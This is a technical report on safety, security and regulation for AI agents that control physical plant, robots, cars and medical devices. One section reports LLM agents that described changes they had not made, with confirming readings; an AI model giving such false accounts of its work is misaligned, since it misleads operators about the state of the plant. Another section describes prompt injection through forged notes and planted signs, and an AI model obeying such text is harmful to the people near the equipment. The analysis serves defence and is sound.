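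Before releasing an update, the manufacturer assesses whether it affects anything covered by the type approval. A new map colour doesn't, so the manufacturer records its assessment and sends the update. A planner that brakes later for pedestrians probably does, and the manufacturer has to ask the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Regulation 156 governs this process but doesn't include a test of whether the new planner drives better. In the United States, the manufacturer could send the same update without NHTSA's approval, and the agency could demand a recall if the update proved dangerous.

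### Substantial modification and impact analysis

Under EU product law, the treatment of a change depends on whether it is a "substantial modification". The AI Act defines this as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change requires a new assessment. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count, which allows something like FDA's plan. The 2026 amendment didn't change this definition.

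The Machinery Regulation has a narrower test. It covers only changes that the manufacturer didn't plan, that create a new hazard or increase a risk, and that call for extra protection, such as a new guard that requires changes to the safety controls. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, so a factory could take on those duties by installing new software on its robot.

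IEC 61508 has no such threshold. Every change to a safety-related system needs the impact analysis described earlier, and often nobody outside the company and its assessor has to approve the change.

| Procedure | What can go ahead without new outside approval | What usually needs it |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | Listed changes that pass the agreed tests | Significant changes outside the plan |
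| UN Regulation 156 | Updates that don't affect the type approval | Updates that do |
| AI Act, for Section A products | Changes planned in the first assessment | Substantial modifications, if the product law requires an outside assessor |
| Machinery Regulation | Changes that aren't substantial | Substantial modifications, for the categories that require an outside assessor |
| IEC 61508 | Depends on the impact analysis and the assessor's role | No general rule, since the standard creates no authority |

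All these procedures depend on the manufacturer knowing when its model has changed. A company that uses a language model over the internet may not know, because the supplier can replace the model without changing its name. The amended AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the supplier will provide. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. These rules aren't on the list that the Commission must carry over to machinery, so a robot maker may have to negotiate the same access itself.

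### When editing a rule changes the safety case

The policies in an action gate are text files, and a company may edit them every day. This is a strength for office agents. If attackers start hiding instructions in invoices, an administrator can block the attack within minutes. A mistaken rule will usually only delay some work.

Suppose a similar file limits the reactor AI's temperature set point to 160 °C, and an engineer raises the limit to 170 °C to increase output. The feed valve still closes at 180 °C, but if the temperature rises by 2 °C a minute after the control system fails, the operators now have at most five minutes to respond before it closes, instead of ten.

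If five minutes is too short, a one-line edit will have left the safety team unable to count the operators as a layer of protection. Losing that layer raises the required level from SIL 2 to SIL 3, as the layer-of-protection calculation in the previous section showed.

An edit to a rule is a safety change if the safety case relies on that rule, or if the edit could make a hazard more frequent, shorten the time to respond, or block or delay an action that makes the equipment safe. A stricter rule can therefore also be dangerous. For example, a rule that denies all the agent's valve commands during a cyberattack could block a command that would make the equipment safe.

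Many edits meet none of these tests. If a fixed limiter that engineers have already proved safe keeps the set point between 150 and 160 °C, operators can narrow the gate's range to 152–158 °C one day and widen it again the next. They need a full impact analysis only to move the fixed limits. FDA's plan works the same way, with careful review of the boundaries so that the company can make changes quickly within them.

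### Do the procedures delay safety improvements?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes were mostly cosmetic and only provided more time. ERTICO, a European transport-technology partnership, considers the amended rules proportionate and friendly to innovation.

Delaying an update can cause harm. Suppose a better pump model would prevent ten cases of severe hypoglycaemia a month, and a new review takes five months. The delay would result in 50 cases that the new model would have prevented. But a bad update might cause 100 extra cases a month and take three months to detect and withdraw, resulting in 300 in total. A review that caught every bad update would prevent more harm than it caused only if more than one update in seven was bad.

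These numbers are invented to illustrate what the dispute depends on. A company that first sent each update to a tenth of its users would cut the harm from a bad update to about 30 cases, which weakens the argument for a long review. Staged release works less well for rare failures, since a small group may have too few cases for anyone to notice. It doesn't work at all for a single reactor, where the first failure could burst the vessel.

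Defenders of review can point to Tandem's app, since version 2.7 was an update. There is little research on how to show that an AI agent is still safe after its model or surroundings change. Mirto and colleagues found that only 14 of their 262 papers dealt mainly with validity over time. This lack of research is a reason for caution about quick releases, but it also means reviewers have few proven methods for judging an update.

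The AI Act's transition rule may be the critics' best example. A manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of an AI product before the high-risk rules begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. A pump maker that launched a model in July 2028 could sell it unchanged for years, but would have to meet the full requirements if it made a significant design change to improve safety.

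Liability law, by contrast, gives manufacturers a reason to update their models. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a missing safety update as well as by a faulty one. The pump maker that kept its old model to avoid the AI Act might therefore have to defend in court its decision to withhold a better one.

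## How security controls differ from safety controls, and where they conflict

An AI-controlled machine needs both security and safety controls, but a newly discovered security flaw can force a company to change equipment that its safety engineers would rather leave alone. Security engineers update their defences often because attackers keep looking for weaknesses. Safety engineers mostly deal with wear and mistakes, and any change may invalidate safety evidence that took months to collect.

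| | Security controls for AI agents | Functional safety |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the failure | An attacker, a manipulated or drifting model, or misused credentials | Worn hardware, or a mistake in specification, design, software or training data |
| What the controls protect | Data, accounts, money and the systems the agent can reach | People and usually the environment |
| How engineers state the target | Rules that every action must satisfy, or the kind of attacker to resist | A maximum rate or probability of dangerous failure, plus required development methods |
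| Evidence | Attack tests, configuration reviews and signed logs | Hazard analysis, failure data, calculations and tests of the whole function |
| Assessor | The vendor, the customer's security team or a certification scheme | Someone independent of the project, and often an authority as well |
| Frequency of change | Daily if necessary | Rarely, and only after an impact analysis |

Most of these differences come from the cause of the failure. An attacker who meets a stronger login will try another way in, whereas a valve corrodes at the same rate whatever alarm the plant installs. Errico cites research in which attackers forged approval requests, so that a person saw one action and approved another. Safety analysts would normally treat that person as a protection that sometimes fails, without asking whether somebody could exploit the approval to cause harm.

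Independent assessment is more common in industrial security than in agent security. In August 2026 the certification programme ISASecure launched a scheme for high-criticality industrial components, according to Automation World's *ISASecure Launches HCSA Certification Scheme For High-Criticality Industrial Components* (2026). The scheme is meant to help manufacturers get their products onto a US list for national security systems.

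### Why an attacker has no failure rate

Control messages often carry a checksum, a number that the sender calculates from the message so that the receiver can detect corruption. With a 24-bit checksum, a randomly garbled message passes the check about one time in 2²⁴, or 16.8 million. That figure applies to random corruption, such as electrical noise, but not to attacks, because an attacker can calculate the correct checksum for a false message and pass every time.

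Attackers also choose their moment. The reactor's layer-of-protection calculation multiplied the figures for the temperature control, the operator's response and the safety function:

0.1 × 0.1 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁵ burst vessels per year

This multiplication assumes that the three failures coincide only by chance. An attacker with access to all three layers could make them fail at once. If such an attack succeeded once in 100 years, the vessel would burst 10⁻² times a year, 500 times the rate the company tolerates, and a more reliable valve would not reduce that rate.

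Long test runs have the same weakness. A software fault might occur only when the software receives an unusual input that arrives by chance once in ten million hours. Someone who discovers that input can send it at any time to every machine that runs the software.

Companies can estimate how often common attacks such as ransomware occur, and the estimates help them set budgets. But those rates depend on attackers' tools and motives, which can change within months. Security standards for equipment therefore tend to describe the level of attacker capability that the equipment should resist.

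### Zones and security levels in industrial plant

IEC 61508 leaves malevolent action to other standards, except in the hazard and risk analysis, according to IEC's scope statement for the third edition. Under IEC's 2025 draft, which gives more detail, engineers must consider malevolent and unauthorized actions in every phase of the lifecycle, but the standard doesn't cover the precautions that keep unauthorized people out. If a security assessment finds a reasonably foreseeable threat, the draft calls measures against it essential.

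Under IEC 61508, the reactor team would have to ask what happens if somebody raises the 180 °C limit at which the feed valve closes, but it would need a different standard to find out how to prevent this. A supplier's claim to comply with IEC 61508 is therefore not evidence that the limit is secure.

For industrial plant, that other standard is IEC 62443. *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (Singapore Standards, 2026) summarizes the risk assessment set out in Part 3-2. The company defines the system and divides it into zones (groups of equipment with similar security needs) and conduits (the connections between zones). It then assesses the risk for each zone and conduit and sets a target security level.

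The reactor's safety system would have its own zone, separate from the ordinary controllers, the AI's servers and the office network. The conduit from the AI to the controllers might carry only temperature set points.

| Security level | Attacker the zone should resist |
|---|---|
| SL 1 | Someone who breaks the rules casually or by accident |
| SL 2 | A deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
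| SL 3 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, moderate resources, industrial knowledge and moderate motivation |
| SL 4 | An attacker with sophisticated methods, extensive resources, industrial knowledge and high motivation |

Security levels (SLs) and SILs both run from 1 to 4, but one can't be converted into the other. A SIL 3 shutdown system might need only SL 2 at an isolated site and SL 4 at a plant that a hostile state wants to damage. Nobody can measure an attacker's motivation, so in practice the security levels are a way of choosing requirements. For example, IEC 62443 requires multi-factor login from untrusted networks at SL 3, and from every network at SL 4.

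IEC TR 63069, a 2019 technical report, explains how to use IEC 61508 and IEC 62443 together. The European edition is CENELEC's *Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2020). The report warns that differing definitions can make the two sets of standards hard to apply to the same plant. Under its approach, security engineers create a protected environment around the safety system, and safety engineers then evaluate the safety functions on the assumption that this protection works. If a security measure and a safety measure interfere with each other, the two teams analyze the trade-off.

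The division between safety and security rightly excludes attacks from the failure-rate calculation, but the calculated SIL no longer describes the system once an attacker gets past the security controls.

The machinery standard IEC 62061 (IEC, 2021) similarly leaves specific security measures to a companion report, which the specification IEC TS 63074 has since succeeded. According to IEC, the report's scope includes the indirect danger that an attack on a machine's availability leads someone to bypass a safety function. If false signals stopped a press 20 times a shift, for instance, workers might tape down the guard switch to get their work done.

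### Attack feasibility in cars

The car industry's cybersecurity engineering standard is ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021. Engineers list what an attacker might want to do, rate the harm, and then rate how feasible each attack is. They rate injuries on the severity scale from ISO 26262, but they don't use that standard's exposure rating, because an attacker can wait until the car is on a motorway.

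One of the standard's example methods adds up points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment that an attack needs. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Suppose an attacker wants to trigger unwanted braking through a car's mobile connection, using public information and an ordinary computer. If this takes an expert (6 points) up to six months (17 points), the total is 23 and the feasibility is low. If AI tools let a proficient person (3 points) do it within a month (4 points), the total drops to 7 and the feasibility rises to high. The car hasn't changed, and the ASIL of its braking software would stay the same.

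UN Regulation 155 makes vehicle security a condition of approval. The authority first certifies the manufacturer's security management system and then assesses the vehicle type, as the Ministero delle Infrastrutture e della Mobilità Sostenibili explains in *UN Regulation No. 155* (2022). The regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance* by VicOne, a car security company. VicOne adds that manufacturers widely use ISO/SAE 21434 to comply.

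Only the vehicle manufacturer can obtain this approval. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that the manufacturer must identify the risks its suppliers introduce and pass security requirements on to them. A company that supplies a driving model would therefore meet Regulation 155 mainly through its contract with the manufacturer.

### Section 524B and medical devices

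In the United States, security is a legal condition for selling connected medical devices. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has covered devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. An insulin pump with a phone app would normally qualify. The manufacturer must give FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of the software components in the device. It must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance of security, and it must release patches for known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle and for critical ones as soon as possible.

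In its guidance on section 524B, FDA asks for a security risk assessment alongside the ISO 14971 process. It tells manufacturers to rate how easily someone could exploit a weakness, because past incidents are a poor guide to the probability of an attack. The evidence includes a threat model, which describes possible attackers and the routes they could take, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in.

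An older case shows why Congress wanted a patching plan before sale. In June 2019 FDA warned that somebody nearby could wirelessly change the settings of certain MiniMed insulin pumps and deliver too much or too little insulin, though it knew of no injuries. Medtronic, the manufacturer, could not adequately update the pumps, so patients had to switch to different models.

### Triton, an attack on a safety system

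In 2017 attackers reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and installed malware known as Triton. According to the indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the attackers designed the malware to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. The indictment names an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, and no court has tested its allegations.

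The Triton malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down, once in June and again in August. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdowns to bugs in the malware, which several safety controllers detected as an anomaly. The controllers put the plant into a safe state, and the investigation that followed uncovered the attack. The FBI calls Triton the first attack on industrial controls that was designed to allow physical damage, environmental harm and deaths.

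The controllers were Schneider Electric's Tricon model, certified for safety functions up to SIL 3. Each has three processors that vote, which protects well against one of them wearing out but much less against someone who can change the software they all run. The certificate was correct, because it covered hardware failures and the quality of development. The shutdowns show that fail-safe design has some value against attackers. But the plant was lucky that the malware had bugs, and the plant had run for about two months between the two shutdowns.

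Schneider Electric released a corrected version in June 2018, though the FBI found older versions still in use in 2022. The FBI warned that attackers could design something similar for other manufacturers' safety systems. It recommends keeping safety systems on isolated networks, sending their data out through one-way links and locking the controllers in cabinets. Giving an AI agent permission to write to a safety controller would undo much of that isolation.

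### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

Attacking industrial equipment used to require rare skills, but AI is reducing that need. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) warned in August that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. The targeted models include safety controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying sites and preparing to disrupt them later. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions about two weeks earlier, allegedly involving Iranian attackers.

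The security company Frenos tested ten AI models on planning attacks against industrial systems, with 2,520 attempts at a complete plan. Three of the models succeeded about 90% of the time, according to *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026). Three others that Frenos also considered frontier models succeeded 18% to 32% of the time. The best foreign open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, reached 36%.

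Frenos sells security testing, and outsiders can't check its results because it didn't name the models. The models also received information about their targets and only had to produce plans. But Frenos gave them fairly simple tools, and better ones might have raised the scores.

On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The same week, CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Neither statement gives the number of attacks that reached control equipment, the figure that would matter most for physical safety.

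*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI wants organizations to respond with automatic containment. Containing an infected office laptop can mean disconnecting it from the network, but disconnecting the controller that runs a reactor's cooling could start a runaway reaction. IEC 62443 addresses this risk by requiring essential functions to keep working when a zone loses its connections. At the reactor, containment could cut the conduit from the AI and leave the conventional controllers running at a fixed set point.

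### A password in an emergency

Security engineers often lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop attackers from guessing. Suppose the reactor's control system locks an operator out for 15 minutes after five wrong passwords. If the temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute and the operators have ten minutes to close the feed, the lockout would run past that limit.

IEC 62443 gives priority to the safety function here. The system must not lock accounts that people need for essential functions, even temporarily, and login checks must not prevent a safety function from starting. Engineers also let anyone in the control room press the wired button that closes the feed, but only an authorized person can reset the system or change its limits. A locked control room door restricts access to the button in place of a password.

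The drawback is that an intruder who gets into the room can stop production. That risk is acceptable for a reactor with a safe shutdown, but not for a ventilator, where an unprotected "off" command could kill the patient. Hospitals often use emergency access instead, which lets staff skip the normal login but records what they do for later review.

### A patch for a safety controller

The August advisory tells operators to install critical patches as soon as possible and also to test every update before using it in production. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but testing delays the patch. Sabin notes that testing and upgrading can also disrupt services that operators must keep running.

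An untested patch can add a large risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that it silently disables the function that closes the reactor's feed valve. The function's average probability of failure was 4.4 × 10⁻³. Until the next proof test, the patch would add about 10⁻², for a total of 1.4 × 10⁻², which moves the function from the SIL 2 band to SIL 1. The risk of delaying the patch is harder to calculate, because it depends on whether an attacker finds the controller before it is patched.

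Operators usually close off the weakness before changing the safety software. They can disconnect the controller from other networks, switch off the vulnerable service or block the messages that exploit it. Engineers then assess the patch's effect on safety, test it on a duplicate controller and install it during a planned shutdown. If isolation isn't possible and an attack seems imminent, the operator may have to shut the process down.

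Designers can make later patches easier by putting network communication on a separate processor from the safety program. A patch to the communication software then needs much less safety testing, provided the designers have shown that this software can't affect the safety program. For medical devices, the FDA usually doesn't require a new submission for a patch that only improves security, but the manufacturer still has to validate the patch.

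### A signature that takes 3 milliseconds

A digital signature can show that a command came from the right sender, but verifying it takes time. Suppose a robot's controller has 10 ms between a sensor reading and the matching motor command, and the existing steps take 8 ms. Verifying a signature takes 1–3 ms in Microsoft's toolkit for software agents, and at 3 ms the robot would miss its deadline.

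Engineers usually solve this with a message authentication code, which resembles a checksum but can be calculated only with a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Dedicated hardware can check one in microseconds. Exchanging keys is slower, so it happens before the machine starts moving, and engineers include the remaining delay in the machine's response time. They often leave the command unencrypted because it rarely matters whether an attacker can read it.

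Short messages require another compromise, because a classic car network message carries only eight bytes of data. AUTOSAR, the car industry's software partnership, has a profile that uses three of those bytes for the authentication code and one for a counter that helps to reject old messages. An attacker who guesses the code gets a forged message accepted one time in 16.8 million, or about once every 47 hours at 100 guesses a second. The receiver should therefore raise an alarm long before then, and no single message should be able to trigger a dangerous movement.

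Engineers also have to decide what the machine does when a check fails. Simply rejecting the message can be unsafe, just as an action gate's refusal can be. The controller might ignore one bad message, continue briefly on the last valid command and then switch to its fallback.

### Is prompt injection a safety or a security matter?

In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in text that it reads as part of its work. One example is the forged maintenance note that made the reactor's AI propose a dangerous temperature. Another would be a printed label with instructions for a warehouse robot to ignore people in the aisle.

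There is a good case for treating prompt injection as a security matter. Errico lists it among the threats that AARM addresses, and somebody usually has to plan it. Testing is also limited because attackers adapt. If 1,000 injection attempts all fail, the 3/n rule puts the success rate of attempts like those below 0.3%, but the next attacker can study the same defences and write something quite different. Security teams are better prepared for adaptive attackers because they can restrict what the model reads, limit its permissions and change the defences quickly.

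But a robot can also obey text that nobody intended for it. It might read an old notice that says "Forklifts: do not stop here" and keep moving when a person steps out. The person would suffer the same injury if an attacker had planted the notice. Here there is no attacker and nothing has broken, so this is the kind of insufficiency that ISO 21448 covers in cars. Even UN Regulation 155 defines a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" and doesn't mention intent.

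Both answers are right, and they lead to different work. Safety engineers should assume that the AI will at some point issue the worst command it can, at the worst moment, much as IEC 62304 assumes that medical software will fail. They then have to show that the equipment stays safe anyway. The fixed limiter on the reactor's set point is meant to ensure this.

Security engineers have to make successful injections rare and keep the attacker away from the limiter, the safety system and their sensors. Injection tests on the model can't show whether the person who forged the note could also log in and raise the limit.

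## Placing an agent gate above a certified safety layer

A plant can let a language model act on a request such as "raise output by 5%" if protection against injury doesn't depend on the model or the gate that checks it. The usual arrangement has four layers. A language-model agent chooses goals or set points. An action gate checks whether the agent has authority for each change and whether the change follows the plant's policies. An ordinary controller then carries out the approved changes. The bottom layer is a certified safety layer, such as a reactor's safety instrumented system, which acts on its own sensor readings and doesn't depend on the layers above.

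Engineers can test this independence by switching off the agent, the gate and the network between them, then checking that the feed valve still closes at 180 °C. The gate must also have no way to change the safety system's settings or block its commands. The command that closes the feed valve never passes through the gate. This answers the most serious objection to action gates on machinery, which is that a refusal can stop an action that would make the equipment safe.

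### "Raise output by 5%"

Suppose a shift supervisor at the reactor types this request (the production figures are invented). The agent reads the recent trends and proposes raising the feed from 1,000 to 1,050 kg an hour and the temperature set point from 155 to 157 °C. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes language models as useful for trade-offs at this level, such as whether to reduce throughput or demand more cooling.

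The gate then checks the proposal. Joo and Kim built a gate of this kind for an air-handling plant in South Korea (*Narrow and Deep*, 2026). Their gate checks whether the agent is allowed to change this set point, whether the value is within range, and whether a person has changed anything recently. It also limits the size of each step, the change per hour and the total change, and enforces a waiting time between changes. At the reactor, the gate would also check the supervisor's authority and any open maintenance permits.

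If the proposal passes, the fixed limiter in the control system raises the set point by at most 1 °C a minute, so the increase takes two minutes. The controller adjusts the valves every second or so. Throughout, the safety system compares its own temperature reading with 180 °C, without any information about the request.

| Layer | What it checks | Typical timescale | What happens if it fails | Risk reduction it may claim |
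|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Whether a change would meet the request | Minutes | The set point stays where it is | None |
| Action gate | Authority, permits, range, step size and waiting time | Under a second, or minutes if a person must approve | It denies the change, and the set point stays where it is | None |
| Controller and limiter | Measured temperature against the set point, and the set point against 150–160 °C | About a second | An alarm sounds, and an operator closes the feed | None for the controller, a factor of 10 for the operator's response |
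| Safety instrumented system | Its own temperature reading against 180 °C | Seconds | A detected fault closes the feed, but a hidden one leaves the reactor without this protection | A factor of 500 |

The credits come from the earlier layer-of-protection calculation, in which the controller's failure causes the accident. The gate gets no credit because it can't prevent that failure, and because the controller and the alarm are already the two elements that IEC 61511 allows on the ordinary control system.

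The limiter already covers accidents that start with a bad set point. The gate could also help prevent them, but engineers can verify the limiter's fixed range and rate much more easily than a gate whose rules change every week.

Approving the request also assumes that engineers have analysed the reactor at 1,050 kg an hour. More feed can mean more heat to remove if the cooling fails. If the hazard analysis stopped at 1,000 kg an hour, the higher feed rate is a modification to the plant, and neither the supervisor nor the gate should be able to approve it. The fixed limiter should therefore also keep the feed within the analysed range.

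### An open hatch and a drifting sensor

Some dangerous requests would get past every layer except the gate. Suppose the agent proposes sending the extra product to tank 3, where a cleaning crew has opened the hatch. The reactor's temperature is normal, so neither the limiter nor the safety system acts. The gate finds the crew's permit and denies the request. Careful plant managers would also have the crew lock the tank's inlet valve shut, since nobody has measured how often the gate misses a permit.

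Other requests are unsafe in ways the gate can't detect. Suppose the controller's temperature sensor has drifted and reads 24 °C too low, so that at a set point of 155 °C the reactor is really at 179 °C. If the agent proposes 157 °C, the reactor would go to 181 °C. The gate approves the proposal, the limiter accepts it, and the controller carries it out correctly, because all three rely on the faulty reading. The safety system, which uses its own sensor, closes the feed.

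A gate can also use the safety system's reading if the plant sends it to the gate over a one-way link. The gate would then detect the 24 °C discrepancy and block the change before the reactor reached its limit. The safety system would still not depend on the gate.

### A robot gate in simulation

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* separates three roles. The agent proposes an action. A "capability package" describes a skill such as grasping, including the permissions it needs, its risk and how to undo it. The governance layer decides whether the skill may run now and supervises it until it ends. An environment profile sets the rules, so the same grasp might run freely in simulation but need lower force and speed near people.

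The researchers tested the design in Gazebo, a robot simulator, with a UR5e arm on a mobile base. In 1,000 randomized trials per task, they compared it with five alternatives, including their own versions of two published robot guardrails, AutoRT and RoboGuard. Half the trials contained an unauthorized action, and the rest contained a problem that arose during the movement, such as excessive force or a person coming too close.

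| Method | Unauthorized actions stopped | Problems detected during movement | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before the action | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
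| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

The three best methods stopped the same share of unauthorized actions because they used the same check before the action. The governance layer's advantage came from monitoring the movement afterwards.

The detection figures are much weaker evidence than they look, because the simulated monitor had no camera. For each problem, the program decided at random whether the monitor detected it, using a probability that the researchers had set between 30% and 90%, depending on the profile. The average setting was 60%, so the measured rate of 61.3% mostly reproduces an input. When the researchers set the probability to 100%, detection rose to 96.4% and unsafe continuation fell to zero.

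The layer detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The trials used four profiles equally often, and the layer checked for people only under the human-shared one, so most of the misses occurred because the other profiles had no such check. If someone in a factory left a robot in its testing profile, the layer would not detect people, even though no component had failed. That is a systematic failure, and a separate laser scanner that ignores the profile would still stop the robot.

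The paper also proves that no request can reach the robot without passing through the gate. The proof doesn't show that the gate decides correctly, and in one set of 1,000 trials, 17 unauthorized actions passed its checks. The checks before an action took less than a microsecond, though messages between programs on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds each. For reflexes such as last-moment collision avoidance, the paper recommends using the controller or a hardware interlock rather than the gate.

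Readers also have to check how much of a design has been implemented. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) describes a robot runtime with timeouts, fallbacks and a safe abort, but says the released code has none of these and only checks actions against rules.

### Gates on process plants

The closest experiment to the reactor example used a simulated acetone plant. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) placed language-model agents above eight ordinary control loops and 11 independent safety functions that the agents could not bypass. They tested the agents in 20 scenarios, each with one or more faults, such as a failed pump or lost cooling.

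| Arrangement | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B, with validation | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no validation | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed rules as the gate | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, a language model as the gate | 15 |

For the weakest agent, using a language model as the judge was worse than having no gate, while fixed rules nearly halved the number of stops. In four scenarios where the plant lost condenser cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single action that would have kept it running, so a better gate would not have helped.

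Safety functions often work by stopping the plant, so a plant stop is not an accident. The experiment therefore measures how well agents and gates keep a plant in production, rather than how well they prevent accidents. The validated agents recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of a $399,000 loss, which is a good reason to install them but doesn't justify a less dependable safety system.

A gate can also block too much. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), an agent chose purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A gate simulated the next 30 minutes and blocked any proposal that would break one of nine limits. Of its 590 blocks, 534 happened because the column's normal purity target was exactly on a safety limit, so tiny deviations counted as violations. At one operating point, the gate rejected the normal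 target at the first step and ended all 50 runs.

The same gate missed the start of a slow drift. The agent sometimes adopted the column's current state as its new target, and each small change looked safe for the next 30 minutes. When the gate intervened, it fell back on the last target it had accepted, which had also drifted. It then rejected the agent's attempt to return to the original target. The gate still reduced the worst control error by more than a factor of ten. A limit on total change, like the one Joo and Kim used, is a simple defence against such drift.

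Joo and Kim's experiment is especially valuable because the equipment was real. In 14 runs, agents tried to bring humidity or temperature into a target band, and succeeded in 12. Of the 61 commands that reached the gate, it refused 25:

- 15 tried to change a set point that the run didn't allow.
- Nine exceeded the limit on total change.
- One was too large a step.

The agents knew the goal but had to discover the limits by trial and error, so these refusals don't mean that 41% of the commands were dangerous. Eleven of the commands concerned the chilled-water set point, which the plant's instructions recommend adjusting together with the air temperature.

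The agents' accounts of their work were less reliable than the gate's records. In at least four runs, agents described changes they had not made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours, while its messages described five changes and gave confirming readings for four of them. An operator who relied on that agent's summary would have been misled about the state of the plant. The gate avoided this problem by reading each value back from the equipment.

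### A record of each decision

Or proposes a common record for such decisions, called an authorization event. It covers one proposed action and the evidence for allowing or refusing it. For the request with the drifting sensor, a gate that also received the safety system's reading might record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observations | Temperature, feed and cooling readings at 10:00 |
| Proposed action | Raise the set point from 155 to 157 °C |
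| Estimated state | Reactor at 155 °C |
| Evidence about that estimate | The safety system's sensor reads 179 °C |
| Active limits | Set point between 150 and 160 °C, sensors within 3 °C of each other |
| Decision | Fallback |
| Replacement action | Return the set point to 150 °C and alert the operators |
| Timing | Decision two seconds after the proposal, before the controller acted |
| Audit trail | Versions of the model and rules, and the reason for the decision |

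The field for evidence about the estimate is the most useful addition to an ordinary log. Without it, an investigator would find an approved command within its permitted range and no sign of a problem. The timing field matters because a correct refusal is useless if it arrives after the machine has moved. For this reason, Or suggests counting interventions that arrive in time separately.

Or also states that runtime guardrails "should not replace certified control, verified hardware limits" or regulatory compliance. Or heads a company in this field and so has a commercial interest in presenting action authorization as a separate need. The caveat is more credible because it limits what such a company can promise.

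### Can one gate govern every machine?

One side of a current disagreement holds that the same governance layer can work across machines if its operator changes the settings. *When Your Agent Has Arms* (van der Laan, 2026) argues that the governance gap is the same in office software and physical systems, and that only the consequences differ. An agent might have permission for each step as it reads a sensor, detects an anomaly and corrects it, yet still cause danger because someone had manipulated the data. A gate that evaluates the whole sequence could catch this in a factory as well as in an office.

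The article is a joint statement by Nemko Digital, part of a testing and certification group, and Kyvvu, which sells a runtime governance platform. Both companies would benefit if customers accepted its argument. The article's three layers of protection are prompts, permissions and runtime enforcement, and do not include a separate conventional safety system.

The environment profiles in *Harnessing Embodied Agents* are a concrete version of the general approach. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) offers another. Its reasoning model supervised a simulated chemical plant, and moving the model to another process would require regenerating only the plant-specific half of its instructions.

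The other side holds that every use needs its own hazard analysis and evidence, as functional-safety standards require. In Or's view, much of this is right, since a shared classification of guardrails would still need limits, fallbacks and evidence thresholds for each domain. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi and Vishnunandan, 2026) starts from one domain's standard, ISO 13482 for service robots. Its gate extracts safety-related properties from a spoken-style command and applies fixed rules to them. In tests that included real robots, the gate accepted far fewer defective commands while still accepting most harmless ones.

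The experiments support sharing software across systems, but not safety evidence. Identity checks, range limits, read-back and logging are much the same for a robot and a reactor. But Rosenthal's gate worked as programmed and still made one operating point unusable, and only someone who understands that column can decide whether to move the target or the limit. Alhazmi's plant-specific half contains the control loops, permitted ranges, alarms and the plant's response to each change, much of what a hazard analysis would have to examine.

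Fallbacks are even harder to transfer. Keeping the last accepted setting is usually reasonable for an air-handling plant, but on an insulin pump it could continue an overdose. A walking robot that kept its last motor command would fall over. A profile can name a different fallback, but somebody still has to build it and show that it works.

None of these studies moved a gate from one kind of machine to another and measured the result. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* leaves tests across environments to later work and doesn't claim that its layer transfers without adaptation. Rosenthal says the case for transfer to other plants rests on the architecture, not on empirical evidence.

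### From a perfect simulator to a real plant

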